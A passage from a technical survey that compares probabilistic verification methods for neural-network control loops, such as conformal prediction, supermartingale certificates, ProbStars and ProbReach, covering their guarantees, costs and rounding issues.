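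The algorithm needs a model in polynomial arithmetic, which rules out tanh networks, and Mallik and Žikelić tested it only on random walks. They also don't assign a distribution to the unknown constants. A user who has such a distribution could combine the two kinds of guarantee. For example, if the probability of failure is at most 0.1 for constants in a set that has probability 0.95, the overall probability of failure is at most 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.145.

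### Limits from test runs

Conformal prediction needs neither equations nor a known distribution. The engineer runs the loop n times and gives each run a score, such as its greatest distance from the planned path. If the next run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it exceeds all n earlier scores with probability at most 1/(n + 1). After 99 runs, the next score will be no higher than the highest earlier score with probability at least 99%.

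This 99% is an average over all sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have collected. For a particular set, the probability can be lower. If ties are impossible, it is below 99% for 37% of such sets and below 97% for 5%. The method in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) therefore gives a guarantee for the set actually collected, with a stated confidence. To claim 99% with 95% confidence in this way, the engineer needs 299 runs, the same number as in an ordinary test with no failures.

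Guaranteeing that failures are very rare is still impractical because it requires too many runs. A limit that the next run exceeds with probability at most one in a million requires at least 999,999 runs, even if the engineer accepts the average guarantee.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the unknown dynamics at each time step. A reachability calculation then checks whether the system stays safe under all dynamics within those bounds. The risks add up over time, so in general, if the bound for each step fails with probability at most 0.02%, a guarantee for 50 steps can fail with probability up to 1%. Ma and colleagues train their controllers to earn a high reward and to extend the period that the guarantee covers.

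An earlier method, presented in *Probabilistic Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Conformal Regression* (Fan, Qin and Deshmukh, 2020), searches a system's whole parameter space for settings that meet a requirement. ProbReach's maps of goal sets identify such settings with certainty, but they require a full model of the system.

A conformal set can also misrepresent what the system can do. According to *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026), it contains the next run with the required probability but need not be close to the full set of reachable states. If one run in a thousand ends in a crash, a correct 99% set may contain no crashes.

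### How the methods compare with ProbReach

| Method | Randomness | Horizon | Cost grows mainly with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbReach enclosures | fixed at the start | limited jumps and time | parameters | two certain limits |
| Input splitting | random inputs | one network output | inputs | two certain limits |
| Neuron splitting | random inputs | one network output | neurons to split | verdict on one threshold, with a confidence level |
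| ProbStars | normal starting values | fixed number of steps | ReLU neurons and steps | lower and upper limits |
| Markov models | new at every step | fixed number of steps | state variables | upper limit on failure |
| Supermartingale certificates | new at every step | can be unlimited | state variables | upper limit on failure |
| Conformal prediction | any repeatable source | length of the test runs | rarity of failure | statistical limit |

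The table describes inputs and limits in exact arithmetic, but programs round numbers. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that a practical tool must account for rounding and that PV does not. Li and colleagues build on the same software library, which runs on PyTorch. PyTorch uses 32-bit numbers by default, and just below 1 these are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Gaps of this size are negligible for an interval 0.01 wide but matter for a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. ProbReach's method accounts for rounding, although some of its published intervals are wrong by more than this rounding error.

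ProbReach's main advantage is the range of models it handles. It gives upper and lower bounds on probabilities for systems with nonlinear differential equations and state-dependent jumps, and it can combine random parameters with nondeterministic ones. PV needs an explicit formula, ProbStars need linear dynamics, and certificates give only an upper bound on the probability of failure. ProbReach is therefore still the most suitable of these methods for a dosing loop with one or two random quantities and a small tanh network. A certificate is more promising for a loop with new noise at every step, because ProbReach would need another parameter for each disturbance.

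ProbReach could also adopt two of PV's techniques. Linear bounds would give much tighter ranges for a network's outputs than plain interval arithmetic does, and splitting each box along one well-chosen dimension at a time would avoid most of the unnecessary boxes. Neither change would affect the proof that the interval is correct. Nobody seems to have built such a version.
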